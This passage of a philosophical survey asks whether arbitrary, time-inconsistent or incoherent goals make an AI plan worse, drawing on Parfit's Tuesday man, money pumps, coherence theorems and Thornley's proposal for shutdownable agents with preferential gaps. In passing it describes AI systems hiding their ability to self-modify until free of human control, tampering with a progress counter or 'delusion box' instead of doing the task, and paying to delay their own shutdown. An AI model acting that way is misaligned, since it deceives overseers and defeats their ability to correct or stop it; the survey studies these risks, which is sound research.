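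On another copy of the post, the commenter yefreitor objected that the Tuesday man's fault has nothing to do with knowledge. In Parfit's description, he knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar, so anyone who assumes that a sufficiently intelligent agent could not share his indifference is assuming the conclusion. Another commenter, Brendan Mooney, was more sympathetic, and thought the connection might be real for some facts and some minds. His example was that people who can vividly imagine life as a slave are less likely to support slavery, whether or not there are objective moral truths. But he found it hard to imagine anyone who lacked the relevant facts about turning people into paperclips, so he doubted that intelligence would make a difference there.

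According to Dung, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Bentham's Bulldog quotes, argues that very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This is only weak evidence that one ability underlies both science and good values, because scientists grow up with much the same concerns as other people, and learning more helps them act on those concerns. The LessWrong discussion gives the example of a child who stops stealing when she learns that it makes the victims suffer. But a psychopath who learned the same fact would carry on. Aaronson accepts that an AI could master moral philosophy without ever using it to question its goal, and denies only that this is trivial.

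### Whether a planner needs values to know what matters

Unlike AIXI, real agents cannot consider every possibility. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the August 2026 paper that calls evolved intelligence value-laden, bases its argument on this difference. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and chess is far simpler than ordinary life. An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore almost everything, and the paper argues that it can do so only because its values act as "relevance filters". Forcing a system to consider only a single measure of success, it says, would make the system less creative and less adaptable, "even towards achieving its overarching objective".

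If this is right, some goals would make an agent plan worse. But chess is an awkward example for the paper. Müller and Cannon count AlphaGo and AlphaZero as already superintelligent at their games, and these programs handle enormous numbers of possible sequences of moves although their only goal is to win. They do need a filter, but they derive it from that goal by learning to estimate which positions are likely to lead to a win.

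Picking out what matters is much harder outside a game. According to the paper, language models can do it because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training texts. It may therefore be difficult to produce a competent system with no trace of ordinary values by training it on such texts. But an agent can know what usually matters without valuing what people value, just as a burglar and a locksmith look at the same parts of a lock despite their different aims.

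The paper also sets the maximizer an unreasonable task when it argues that an AI bent on making paperclips could never list everything that might get in its way, from hurricanes and termites to nesting birds. Ambitious people never make such a list either, and they deal with most obstacles as they come up. The objection is also to having a single overriding goal, which is different from having an irrational one. Parfit's Tuesday man cares about pleasure and pain on the other six days of the week, so he has plenty of ordinary values to guide his attention.

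*Architectural Wisdom* separates wisdom about goals from intelligence but acknowledges that the two may "share substrate and computation". If the same learned connections do both jobs, damage to one ability may also impair the other, even if the designer treats them as separate components. The extent of the impairment would depend on the system.

### An agent that sees the fault and is unmoved

Imagine an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible north of the equator and doesn't care about paperclips anywhere else. If someone asks whether crossing the equator makes a paperclip less valuable, it says it can't think of any reason why that would be so. It can predict which objections moral philosophers will raise to its goal, and could write a better paper on the subject than any of them. When it studies metals, it rejects theories with arbitrary exceptions because they would lead to bad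 predictions and fewer paperclips, but it keeps pursuing its own goal.

This agent has noticed everything that a good scientist must notice, according to the argument from science. An arbitrary exception in a theory is a sign that the theory will make false predictions, which would interfere with the agent's plans. But a final goal makes no predictions, so an arbitrary exception in it can't make them false. The agent can therefore have a good reason to correct its theories without having a similar reason to correct its goal.

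Dung makes a similar point about morality. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering questions about what it ought to do, and still not care. He compares it to the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well in theory but feels no motivation to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Philosophers called strong internalists deny that such a person makes sincere moral judgements, because they hold that such a judgement always brings some motivation or reason to act. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward internalism, and about 45 per cent accepted or leaned toward the opposing view.

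This dispute makes little difference to planning. Strong internalists would say that the paperclip maker doesn't really judge its goal to be arbitrary, and only uses the word as others do, because the judgement has no influence on what it wants. But they could accept that it can detect the arbitrary distinction and predict what people will say about it. The paperclip maker also lacks ethical sensitivity in Railton's sense, which requires an appropriate response as well as detection, but its ability to detect is unimpaired.

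Müller and Cannon ask whether an AI could have moral insight without moral motivation. They also ask whether an AI with no motivation at all would pose an existential risk. The second question doesn't apply to the paperclip maker, which is strongly motivated to make paperclips.

Competent planners constantly act on distinctions that they know to be arbitrary. An accountant has to work with a British tax year that ends on 5 April, even though nothing in nature makes that date special. A defender of the common-ability argument could say that a good scientist must abandon theories that contain arbitrary distinctions, not just notice the distinctions, and that an agent with a strong habit of doing this might abandon arbitrary goals too. But a planner with such a sweeping habit would be incompetent. Planners have to learn when an arbitrary distinction is a sign of error and when it is something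 to work with, and an agent could treat its own goal in the second way.

How much an irrational goal reveals about an agent's planning therefore depends on where the goal came from. People often reconsider their goals, so if someone has pursued an absurd goal for years, we may reasonably suspect that they reflect poorly on other things too. Dung thinks that the final goals of many current AI systems come from processes that are independent of their reasoning. An absurd goal in such a system would be evidence about its training, but only weak evidence of how well it plans. An AI that could not recognize arbitrary distinctions in any domain would be less dangerous, but poor scientific work would be the clearest sign of that inability.

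## Whether arbitrary, pointless or self-defeating goals make planning worse

An agent can weigh evidence as well as anyone and still lose time, resources or abilities because of what it wants. The obvious case to check is Parfit's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, the attitude that philosophers most often call irrational.

### Three versions of the Tuesday man

In the passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit describes a man who never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, but minds it as anyone would when the day comes. He prefers great suffering on a coming Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. His concerns therefore change at midnight, when he starts to mind pain that he didn't care about on Monday.

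The philosopher Sharon Street defended this kind of indifference in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. According to a blog post written in reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she distinguishes two ways to imagine the man. In the first, his preferences change at midnight, so his earlier and later selves work against each other. The earlier selves schedule an agonizing operation for Tuesday to avoid some lesser pain afterwards, and the Tuesday self tries to get out of it. In the second, the man, whom Street calls Indy, stays indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. He regularly becomes detached from pain, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the heat of burning coals. Street argues that Indy is not so obviously irrational once we imagine him in detail, because he doesn't suffer from his pain in the ordinary way.

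*Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (Sobel 2011) explains Parfit's distinction between disliking a sensation and wanting not to be in a state one dislikes. People can dislike only the sensations they are having now, but they can want to avoid future ones. This distinction helps to separate the man who changes at midnight from Indy. The man has no wish to avoid next Tuesday's pain but will dislike it when it arrives, while Indy won't mind it even then.

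The blog post objects that Indy may not be indifferent to suffering, and may just prefer to have his pains when they don't bother him. It proposes a test with a machine that can produce any experience. Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, with whatever brainwashing is needed to stop him from detaching himself from the pain. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable. The post therefore argues for a third version of Indy, whose pains feel the same every day and whose preferences refer to Tuesday as such, and concludes that this man is as irrational as ever.

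A man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he can still plan well. If his indifference lasts through Tuesday, he has no reason to undo that day what he arranged beforehand. He has to keep track of the date, but that is easy. Indy can also keep to his plans. The man has a reason to work against himself only if his concerns change at midnight, as Parfit's wording implies they do.

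### What the change at midnight costs

Suppose that on Sunday the man must choose between a pain of 100 on Tuesday and a pain of 1 on Wednesday. On Sunday the Tuesday pain counts for nothing to him, so he chooses it. On Tuesday it counts in full, and he can cancel it only by accepting a pain of 10 on Wednesday. He accepts, and so suffers a pain of 10 on Wednesday when he could have had a pain of 1. He would have preferred the pain of 1 by both his Sunday and his Tuesday standards, so he has done worse at achieving his own goals.

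*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) uses economists' terms for two kinds of planner with changing preferences. A naive planner doesn't foresee that it will change its mind, while a sophisticated one does. A sophisticated Tuesday man knows on Sunday that he would cancel the Tuesday appointment, so he is choosing between a pain of 10 and a pain of 1, both on Wednesday, and he chooses the pain of 1. If he can make the Tuesday appointment irrevocable by accepting a pain of 0.2 on Wednesday, he will prefer that on Sunday.

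| What he does | What he feels | Sunday's count | Tuesday's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses Tuesday, then cancels | 10 on Wednesday | 10 | 10 |
| Foresees the cancellation and chooses Wednesday | 1 on Wednesday | 1 | 1 |
| Makes the Tuesday appointment irrevocable | 100 on Tuesday and 0.2 on Wednesday | 0.2 | 100.2 |

Judged by what he cares about on Sunday, the best result would be 0, which he would get by suffering on Tuesday without cancelling or paying to bind himself. The naive man falls short of this by 10, and foresight cuts the shortfall to 1 or less. As long as cancelling costs less than 100, the naive man loses that cost, while the sophisticated man loses only the smallest of the price of cancelling, the Wednesday pain of 1, and the price of binding himself. Better planners therefore lose less by having this goal, and the agents that people worry about most are very good planners.

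In the last row, the man does best by the standards he holds on Sunday and far worse by those he holds on Tuesday. He has no single goal throughout the week, so it is hard to say whether his goal attainment has gone up or down. Miller and Yampolskiy quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's description of a life as "a succession of separate selves", whose preferences may conflict. In those terms, the Sunday self has planned well, and his plan has frustrated the Tuesday self's preferences.

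Philosophers disagree about whether the man has any reason on Sunday to avoid Tuesday's pain. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, counts Street among those who think that all reasons come from present desires, except reasons to take the means to something else. Sobel holds that if someone will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to make it easier to get. Shemmer objects that Sobel's defence of this principle assumes that future concerns already count in the present. The dispute has a limited effect on the man's behaviour. If he followed Sobel's principle, he would choose the pain of 1, and he would make the same choice from foresight alone unless he could bind himself for less.

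### Ordinary impatience

The disadvantage comes from the change in preferences, not from the odd reference to Tuesday. Miller and Yampolskiy give an example without an arbitrary exception. An agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday it learns that it can have 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. It values these at 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so it plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday the 16 is available immediately and is worth 16, but the 30 is still a day away and is worth 30/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16.

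Economists usually avoid such reversals by assuming that a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay, so the ranking of two future rewards stays the same as they come nearer. But Miller and Yampolskiy point out that almost every other way of discounting the future permits reversals, and that Paul Samuelson, who introduced the standard form, stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary. The agent that takes the 16 is rational by the usual economic definition, which requires that its preferences at any given moment be complete, transitive and reflexive, and that it do what it most prefers.

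Philosophers also disagree about whether preferences that depend only on when something happens are always open to criticism. In an abstract listed on PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for Street's paper, Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson (2011) argue against Parfit that such preferences are not always irrational, and that time can be a "normatively neutral" ground for a preference. If they are right, some preferences could lead an agent to undo its own plans without being open to criticism for depending on time.

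An agent that can edit its own goals has another remedy. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, it could start dividing each reward by 1 + *t* + *m*, where *t* is the number of days until the reward arrives and *m* is the number of days since the edit. If it makes the edit on Monday, it still values the two rewards at 8 and 10 on Tuesday, so it waits as planned. The Tuesday man could similarly make himself indifferent to Tuesday pain on Tuesdays as well. He would then be much like the blog post's third version, with the same arbitrary distinction in his preferences but no reason to cancel anything.

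Miller and Yampolskiy list several reasons why an AI might not make such a change:

- Its designers may have prevented it from editing its goals.
- It may have other goals that conflict with the edit.
- It may be able to bind its future self more cheaply.
- It may wish to hide its ability to modify itself until it is free of human control.
- It may be too busy, since even a delay of a few nanoseconds could put some of the resources of an expanding universe permanently out of reach.
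- It may be unable to rely on a fixed measure of elapsed time, because clocks run at different rates near a black hole or close to the speed of light.

Binding can reduce an agent's power. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the AI might give its later self less intelligence, fewer resources or worse information, so that the later self would find it safer to follow the old plan than to make a new one. An AI that did this every Monday night would be weaker on Tuesdays. As they acknowledge, this is risky for the AI, and it fails if the later self will face too many situations for the earlier one to give instructions about. The AI would also be weakening itself to solve a problem that it might solve completely by editing itself.

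They think an AI whose goals emerged unpredictably would almost certainly have changing preferences, because most ways of discounting the future produce them. But how many ways of discounting have this effect is a weak guide to what engineers will build, since a training method may favour some over others.

### Arbitrary and pointless goals that cost nothing

Suppose an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible, except that paperclips made on a Tuesday don't count. This goal is as arbitrary as the Tuesday man's, but it doesn't change. On Sunday the AI plans to make no paperclips on Tuesday, and on Tuesday it still has no reason to make any, so it spends the day gathering steel, repairing its machines and designing better ones.

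If an ordinary paperclip maximizer can make 1,000 paperclips a day but has to stop for maintenance one day a week, it makes 6,000 a week. An AI that makes paperclips every day except Tuesday can do its maintenance on Tuesdays and make the same number. If the machines never need maintenance, the ordinary maximizer makes 7,000 a week at first, but the other AI can spend Tuesdays building more machines. It might even avoid stopping. Kiritimati, a Pacific island, keeps the same clock time as Honolulu but is a day ahead, so an AI with a factory in each place would always have one where it was not Tuesday.

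Even a very strange, arbitrary condition in a goal need not make planning harder. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, mention an AI that wants one thing if a certain mathematical conjecture is false and another if it is true. They note that it would not need to change its goal once somebody settled the conjecture, except perhaps to save memory. Until then, it could collect whatever would be useful in either case.

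Pointless goals such as counting the sand on Boracay or calculating digits of pi are also easy to plan for, because progress is easy to measure and nothing in the goal interferes with the agent's reasoning. Parfit imagines a person who wants to be in great pain at some future time. That person would probably plan badly while in pain, but only because pain is distracting, as it would be for someone who accepted the same pain to have a life-saving operation.

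Parfit (1984), who made the Tuesday man famous in *Reasons and Persons*, did not rely on the claim that clear thinking would rid an agent of pointless desires. If the claim were true, any agent that still had such desires would not be thinking clearly. Parfit considers it as a reply open to supporters of the Deliberative Theory, which holds that people have most reason to do what would best achieve the things they would want if they knew the facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. He says these supporters could make the claim true by definition, but they would then have to decide which desires are irrational before they could say what counts as thinking clearly. If they mean it as a factual claim, he considers its truth "hard to predict".

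### Goals that damage the agent

Parfit suggests that one irrational desire people actually have is the impulse to jump at the edge of a precipice, which they feel even when they have no wish to die. Anyone who acted on it would lose the ability to do anything else. Similarly, if Bostrom's hypothetical mind with an urgent desire to be stupid deleted most of its own software, it would fully achieve its goal but lose most of its power to affect the world.

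How much safety a self-defeating goal provides depends on its details. A mind that wants to become stupid at once may harm nobody, but one that wants to stay stupid for as long as possible must first use its intelligence to make sure that no engineer will repair it. It might build a capable guardian before giving up its own abilities, and its loss of intelligence would then protect nobody.

A goal of being irrational is harder to assess. Miller and colleagues repeat Omohundro's argument that a rational agent will do better than an irrational one in almost any situation. They allow two exceptions, one of which is an agent whose final goal partly involves being irrational. If having a pointless end is enough to satisfy this agent, it can plan as well as ever. If it has to make one foolish decision a day, it can choose a trivial one, such as sorting the same file twice. But if it wants to choose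 the worst means to all its other ends, it will ruin its own projects and lose power. Even then it needs some skill, because an agent can't reliably choose the worst option unless it can identify it.

### Impossible goals and self-deception

An agent whose final goal is to square the circle will never succeed, but it may still plan well and become very powerful. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) allows for such agents in its restatement of the orthogonality thesis, which says that an optimizer could pursue any state of the world, "possible or not". It also quotes Yudkowsky's recipe for a paperclip maximizer, which is to work out how many paperclips each action would lead to and connect the answer to the agent's outputs.

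The recipe gives no guidance to a circle-squarer that is certain the task is impossible. But if its goal were slightly different, to come as close as possible to squaring the circle, it could always make further progress, because compass-and-straightedge constructions can come as close as one likes to the right area. An engineer who set an impossible goal in the hope of making a system harmless would therefore be relying on the system's complete certainty that the goal is impossible and on the goal's exact wording.

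Self-deception allows an agent to feel successful when it is not. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI with a memory unit, the "utilometer", that records its progress toward some goal. The AI discovers that it can raise the number more easily by tampering with the unit than by making progress. They doubt that the AI has changed its goal, since an agent that cared about the original goal would judge the tampering by that goal and see nothing to gain. They think the designers were wrong about what the AI wanted, and that it had always wanted a high number and did the work the designers valued only as a means to it.

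If that is right, the AI achieves its own goal very well, and only the designers' goal has failed. Its power then depends on what it has to do to keep the number high. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) analysed idealized agents that could use a "delusion box" to replace their sensory inputs with inputs of their choice. An agent that sought reward would use the box, and so would one whose goal was for its inputs to meet some condition. An agent that sought knowledge would not, because invented inputs would teach it nothing about the world. An agent that feeds itself false information should become worse at predicting its surroundings. But Ring and Orseau also found that if the surroundings could alter the agent's code, the reward-seeking agent would, under reasonable assumptions, behave just like an agent whose only task was to survive. It would have to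 track its real surroundings well enough to protect itself and the box.

### Goals without an upper limit

Some goals can leave an AI unable to rank its options. Suppose an AI values every additional paperclip as much as the last, without limit, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. A gamble pays 2 paperclips with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected total, which is therefore infinite. The same gamble with a million paperclips added is better, but its expected total is also infinite, so the AI cannot rank it higher. If some results are losses, the expected total may be undefined.

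This can also happen outside a casino. The idealized agent AIXI halves a theory's starting weight for each extra bit in its description. Specifying a one followed by ten billion zeros takes perhaps a hundred bits, which reduces the weight of a theory that some action will produce that many paperclips by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>. But the number of paperclips is so large that the theory still dominates the calculation, until the agent considers another theory that predicts even more.

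Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable theory consistent with its observations and doesn't let these probabilities shrink too fast. He proved that if the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, none of its options has a defined expected utility.

An agent that followed the definition strictly could not compare its options here, so it would lose both its ability to achieve its goal and its power. It could only choose at random or do nothing. A practical agent might ignore theories below some very small probability, or stop counting paperclips beyond some very large number, and then carry on much as before. If it did neither, it might give away its resources to anyone who promised an enormous enough reward. An agent that wanted as much human happiness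 as possible, without limit, would have the same problem, because the mathematics does not depend on the goal being paperclips.

### Irrational ends that help

A final goal that can be criticized as irrational can also make an agent more effective. Suppose Alice would gain 3 units by treating an AI badly, and the AI would lose 10. The AI could punish her afterwards, but she would lose 5 units and it would lose 2 more. If it cares only about paperclips, it has no reason to punish her once the harm is done. Alice knows this and ignores the threat. If the AI also visibly wants revenge, even when revenge would bring it nothing else, Alice expects to lose more than she gains. She leaves the AI alone, and it avoids losing the 10 units.

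Miller and colleagues discuss games of this kind and argue that an AI might deliberately give itself such desires. They think this is likely mainly when the AI expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. In the other, related exception to Omohundro's argument, others treat an agent worse because they know it is rational, so it may do better by being less rational.

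The same goal can therefore be a disadvantage in one environment and harmless in another. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI far more powerful than everyone around it can keep almost any goal. If it faces a few strong rivals, it will probably modify its goal somewhat. If it competes with many equals that are all barely surviving, each can gain a slight advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal, until they all have nearly the same goal. This pressure would erode a goal of relieving suffering as much as a goal of making paperclips, since both divert resources from survival.

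### Criticizable goals and costly goals

The table sorts four final goals by whether they are open to rational criticism, under standards like Parfit's, and by how much they hamper planning.

| | Little or no cost to planning | Heavy cost to planning |
|---|---|---|
| Open to rational criticism | Making as many paperclips as possible, not counting those made on Tuesdays | Becoming stupid as soon as possible |
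| Not open to rational criticism | Having enough water to drink | Giving everyone born in the next thousand years a good life |

Giving future people good lives is an admirable goal, but it is very hard to plan for. An agent with this goal has to predict the effects of its actions over centuries, decide what makes a life good, and weigh the interests of people who will exist only if it acts in certain ways. It will get almost no feedback in time to correct its mistakes. It may also have more reason than a paperclip maximizer to simplify its goal to save storage, because a conception of a good life has many more parts than a count of paperclips.

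Every cell has an example, so being open to criticism is neither sufficient nor necessary for a goal to harm the agent. It could still make harm more likely. This is clearly so for self-defeating goals, but almost by definition, since critics object to the damage these goals do to the agent. Changing preferences are a less trivial case. Many philosophers would fault the Tuesday man for making plans that he will pay to undo, and the payment is a real loss, though a good planner can keep it small.

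When people call a paperclip maximizer irrational, they usually mean that its goal is arbitrary or pointless. Neither trait seems to make planning harder. Pointless goals may even be easier to plan for than admirable ones, because the standard examples are so simple, though no one has taken a representative sample of possible goals and it is not clear what such a sample would be. Someone who wanted to know how well an AI would plan could learn more from whether its goals stay the same over time than from whether they have any point.

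## Whether incoherent preferences make planning worse

The Tuesday man works against himself because his preferences change at midnight. Preferences can also conflict at a single moment, and an agent with circular preferences is vulnerable to a money pump. Some writers on AI think no advanced system would have this fault because its losses would be too great.

### A money pump with and without foresight

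Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will always pay $1 to swap one of these for another it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and $1, and it accepts. The trader then offers B for C and $1, and then A for B and $1. The AI accepts both offers, so it holds A again and is $3 poorer. Unless its preferences have changed, the trader can start again.

An AI that plans well might know about all three offers in advance, but whether this helps depends on the trader. Suppose he leaves for good as soon as the AI refuses an offer. The AI knows that if it accepted the second offer, it would also accept the third and end up with A. It prefers C to A, so it refuses the second offer and keeps C, having paid $1 for something it wanted.

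Now suppose that the trader visits three times whatever happens, and each time offers the thing that the AI prefers to what it is holding. The AI will accept on the last visit. If it holds C on the second visit, accepting will leave it with A in the end and refusing will leave it with B. It prefers A to B, so it accepts. If it had refused the first offer, similar reasoning would lead it to buy C on the second visit and B on the third. Accepting the first offer leads back to A instead, so it accepts that one too. It pays for all three trades and ends up with what it started with, even though it foresaw this.

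| How the AI and the trader behave | The AI ends with | It has paid |
|---|---|---|
| The AI considers one offer at a time | A | $3 |
| The AI foresees every offer, and the trader leaves after a refusal | C | $1 |
| The AI foresees every offer, and the trader visits three times regardless | A | $3 |

The AI could keep A and all its money by refusing every offer, but each time it would have to turn down something it prefers.

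### The argument that advanced AI will be coherent

Omohundro and Yudkowsky inspired an argument that advanced AI will not have preferences like these. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out a version of it in order to reject it. The argument relies on four axioms, or conditions on an agent's preferences:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
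- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery ticket with some chance of A to a ticket with the same chance of B, when the tickets are otherwise alike.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B when the chance of C is high enough.

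Mathematicians have proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if it gave every outcome a numerical value and always chose the action with the highest expected utility. To get from this theorem to a prediction about AI, the argument needs three premises, which Bales calls exploitability, avoidance and informativeness:

1. Someone can offer an agent that violates any of the axioms a series of trades that ends in a sure loss.
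2. Advanced AI will not be open to such exploitation.
3. Knowing that an AI acts as if it maximized expected utility helps people to predict what it will do.

Premise (1) fails for continuity, because nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate it. Suppose an AI would like an extra factory but will not accept any risk of nuclear war to get one. It violates continuity. If it already had the factory and some risk of war, it would pay a penny to remove the risk, whether that risk was 10 per cent, 0.1 per cent or far smaller. The AI gets something for its penny, so it has not suffered a sure loss, though its choice may seem strange.

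A swindler might try to exploit an AI whose goal has no upper limit by promising it something of infinite value in return for £100. Bales points out that the AI would first have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 could do more for its goal elsewhere. It would probably refuse. Such an AI may therefore be harder to swindle than it first appears, provided that it can compare its options at all.

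Premise (3) fails because anyone can describe any behaviour as maximizing expected utility. In Bales's example, an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may value a banana most at the first moment, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third. Its preferences would then satisfy every axiom, though they look circular, and it would have got what it wanted each time.

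Whether the agent's preferences are circular or depend on the time, it has three fewer pennies to spend. If they depend on the time, the loss has not set back its goals. But its power to affect the world falls by the same small amount in both cases, so the people around it are equally safe. Bales concludes that predicting an AI's behaviour requires some knowledge of what it wants.

### Who would exploit a superintelligence

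Premise (2) assumes that developers will put enormous effort into making AI capable, discard weaker systems, and use AI to help with the work. If vulnerability to money pumps makes AI less competent, this effort should remove it. Bales agrees that the effort will tend to reduce the vulnerability, but he doubts that it will remove every weakness, because the benefit is small and the drawbacks may be considerable.

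A trader can profit from an AI's circular preferences only by knowing what they are, wanting to exploit them and controlling the things the AI wants. If the preferences concern a rare mineral, for instance, the trader needs access to it. Bales also observes that people usually exploit one another through fraud, force or superior knowledge, and coherent preferences don't protect against these. He leaves open whether other AIs could exploit the system more easily if they could read its code.

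People could hardly rely on a money pump to contain a superintelligence. They would have to keep supplying it with things it wanted, and an AI strong enough to take those things by force would not need to buy them.

An agent can also lose resources without an exploiter, if ordinary events present its options in an unfortunate order. For example, an AI with circular preferences among three sites for its computers might find each week that a site it prefers to its current one has become available, and spend 1 per cent of its resources on moving there. With no other gains or losses, it would have 59 per cent of its original resources after a year. But if its other activities increased its resources by 2 per cent a week, it would end the year with about 1.7 times its original resources and so be more powerful than when it began, though a coherent AI that stayed put would have 2.8 times.

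Some powerful institutions already have circular preferences. Bales imagines a company board on which Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's preferences can be coherent, but if the board decides by majority vote, it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies compete fiercely and many still let their boards vote, so the losses from circular preferences can't be ruinous. Bales also cites evidence that people violate the axioms in various ways while many other animals come close to satisfying them. Greater intelligence may make coherence harder, because an agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

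Removing incoherence also takes effort and computing power. Engineers could instead use that effort to improve an AI's understanding of financial markets, which might protect it from larger losses. And if an agent distinguishes possible situations finely enough, no feasible amount of computing will let it always choose the option with the highest expected utility. Bales therefore expects AI to come closer to coherence mainly in situations that it meets often or where exploitation is a serious risk.

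### Whether an agent would repair itself

An incoherent AI might correct its own incoherence. Miller and colleagues infer from Omohundro's argument that a somewhat irrational AI would usually benefit from making itself rational, unless its goal includes being irrational or others would treat it worse if it became rational.

The argument works well when the agent has a clear goal but pursues it badly. A paperclip maximizer that habitually makes wasteful swaps can judge which version of itself would make more paperclips. But an agent whose final preferences are circular has no such standard for comparing versions of itself.

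Bales illustrates the difficulty with an AI that designs its own successor. The AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so it must remove at least one of these preferences to make the successor coherent. Suppose the successor prefers A to C. It will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, and by the first AI's standards it will have paid to make things worse. This assumes that the first AI cares which outcome comes about, whoever gets it. The first AI also can't settle on a best repair, because its preferences about which outcome the successor ends up with form the same cycle.

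A large enough loss would still give the AI a reason to change its preferences. If a trader ran the pump a hundred times, the AI would be left with A and would have lost $300. If it had changed its preferences to keep A, it would have both A and the $300, which is better even by its original preferences. An agent therefore has the clearest reason to repair itself when its incoherence causes large losses. A fault that causes only small losses may last much longer, but it gives people little protection.

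Bales is unsure whether advanced AI will modify itself. Even if it doesn't, its developers are likely to notice persistent waste of resources, and they have their own reasons to fix the problem. If people were relying on that waste for safety, a routine improvement could remove their protection.

### Gaps in an agent's preferences

An agent can also violate the axioms by lacking a preference where they require one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), argues that this kind of incoherence need not leave an agent worse off.

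Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference between two options. Someone choosing between two pots that each contain $10 is indifferent, and she will choose whichever pot gains an extra dollar. She may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg may not give her one. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. The completeness axiom allows indifference but rules out preferential gaps.

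Gaps seem to expose an agent to a money pump. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She doesn't prefer these to the album, so she may trade them for it. She also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so she may then trade the album for the egg. She now has only the egg, though she prefers the egg and the dollar she started with.

Her preferences don't force her to make either exchange, however. Thornley proposes that such an agent should never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. She has no preference between the egg and the album, so she never has to choose something she likes less to follow this policy. Thornley shows that this holds generally for agents that know what offers are coming, can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones,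 and have no circular preferences.

The last condition matters because the same policy would protect the AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A only by making it act against a preference. After giving up A for C, the AI would have to refuse B because it considers B worse than A, even though it prefers B to C.

Thornley also reports that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money-pump arguments assumes completeness when it defends the other three axioms. If the argument for completeness fails, the book's defence of the others is weakened too. Bales, who asks only whether an AI's behaviour can be modelled as coherent, suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds. But a planner that follows Thornley's policy avoids the loss, whether or not philosophers count the gaps in its preferences as irrational.

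### Gaps designed for shutdown

Thornley proposes deliberately giving AI systems preferential gaps so that they do not resist being switched off. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), several theorems suggest that agents will often have a reason to prevent or cause their own shutdown, but all of them assume complete preferences.

Under the proposal, an agent should have preferences between many trajectories (possible courses of events up to shutdown) of the same length, but never between trajectories of different lengths. An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (June 2026) gives the example of an AI writing a policy memo. If it shuts down after 40,000 steps, its memo can score 7 or 6. If it asks for more time and runs for 60,000 steps, its memo can score 10 or 8. An agent with the intended preferences chooses at random between the short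 run that scores 7 and the long run that scores 10, and never chooses the 6 or the 8.

In the wider world, an agent usually affects only the probability of being shut down at a given time. Thornley argues that, with some further conditions, an agent with these gaps will never pay to change that probability. The June version illustrates this with an AI that is drafting a speech for a mayor:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Expected score |
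|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the timing alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend effort on delaying shutdown | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximizes its expected score will give up a point to delay shutdown. An agent with the intended preferences compares the scores separately for each shutdown time, finds that delaying loses it a point in both cases, and does not delay shutdown. It behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect when it is shut down.

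### Training the gaps

Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first trained simple agents in this way, using small grids on which they collected coins. The agent plays many rounds without remembering the earlier ones, and earns less for choosing a length that it has chosen often. In the version that Cullen and colleagues use, a coin of value *c* earns a reward of

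λ<sup>*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*

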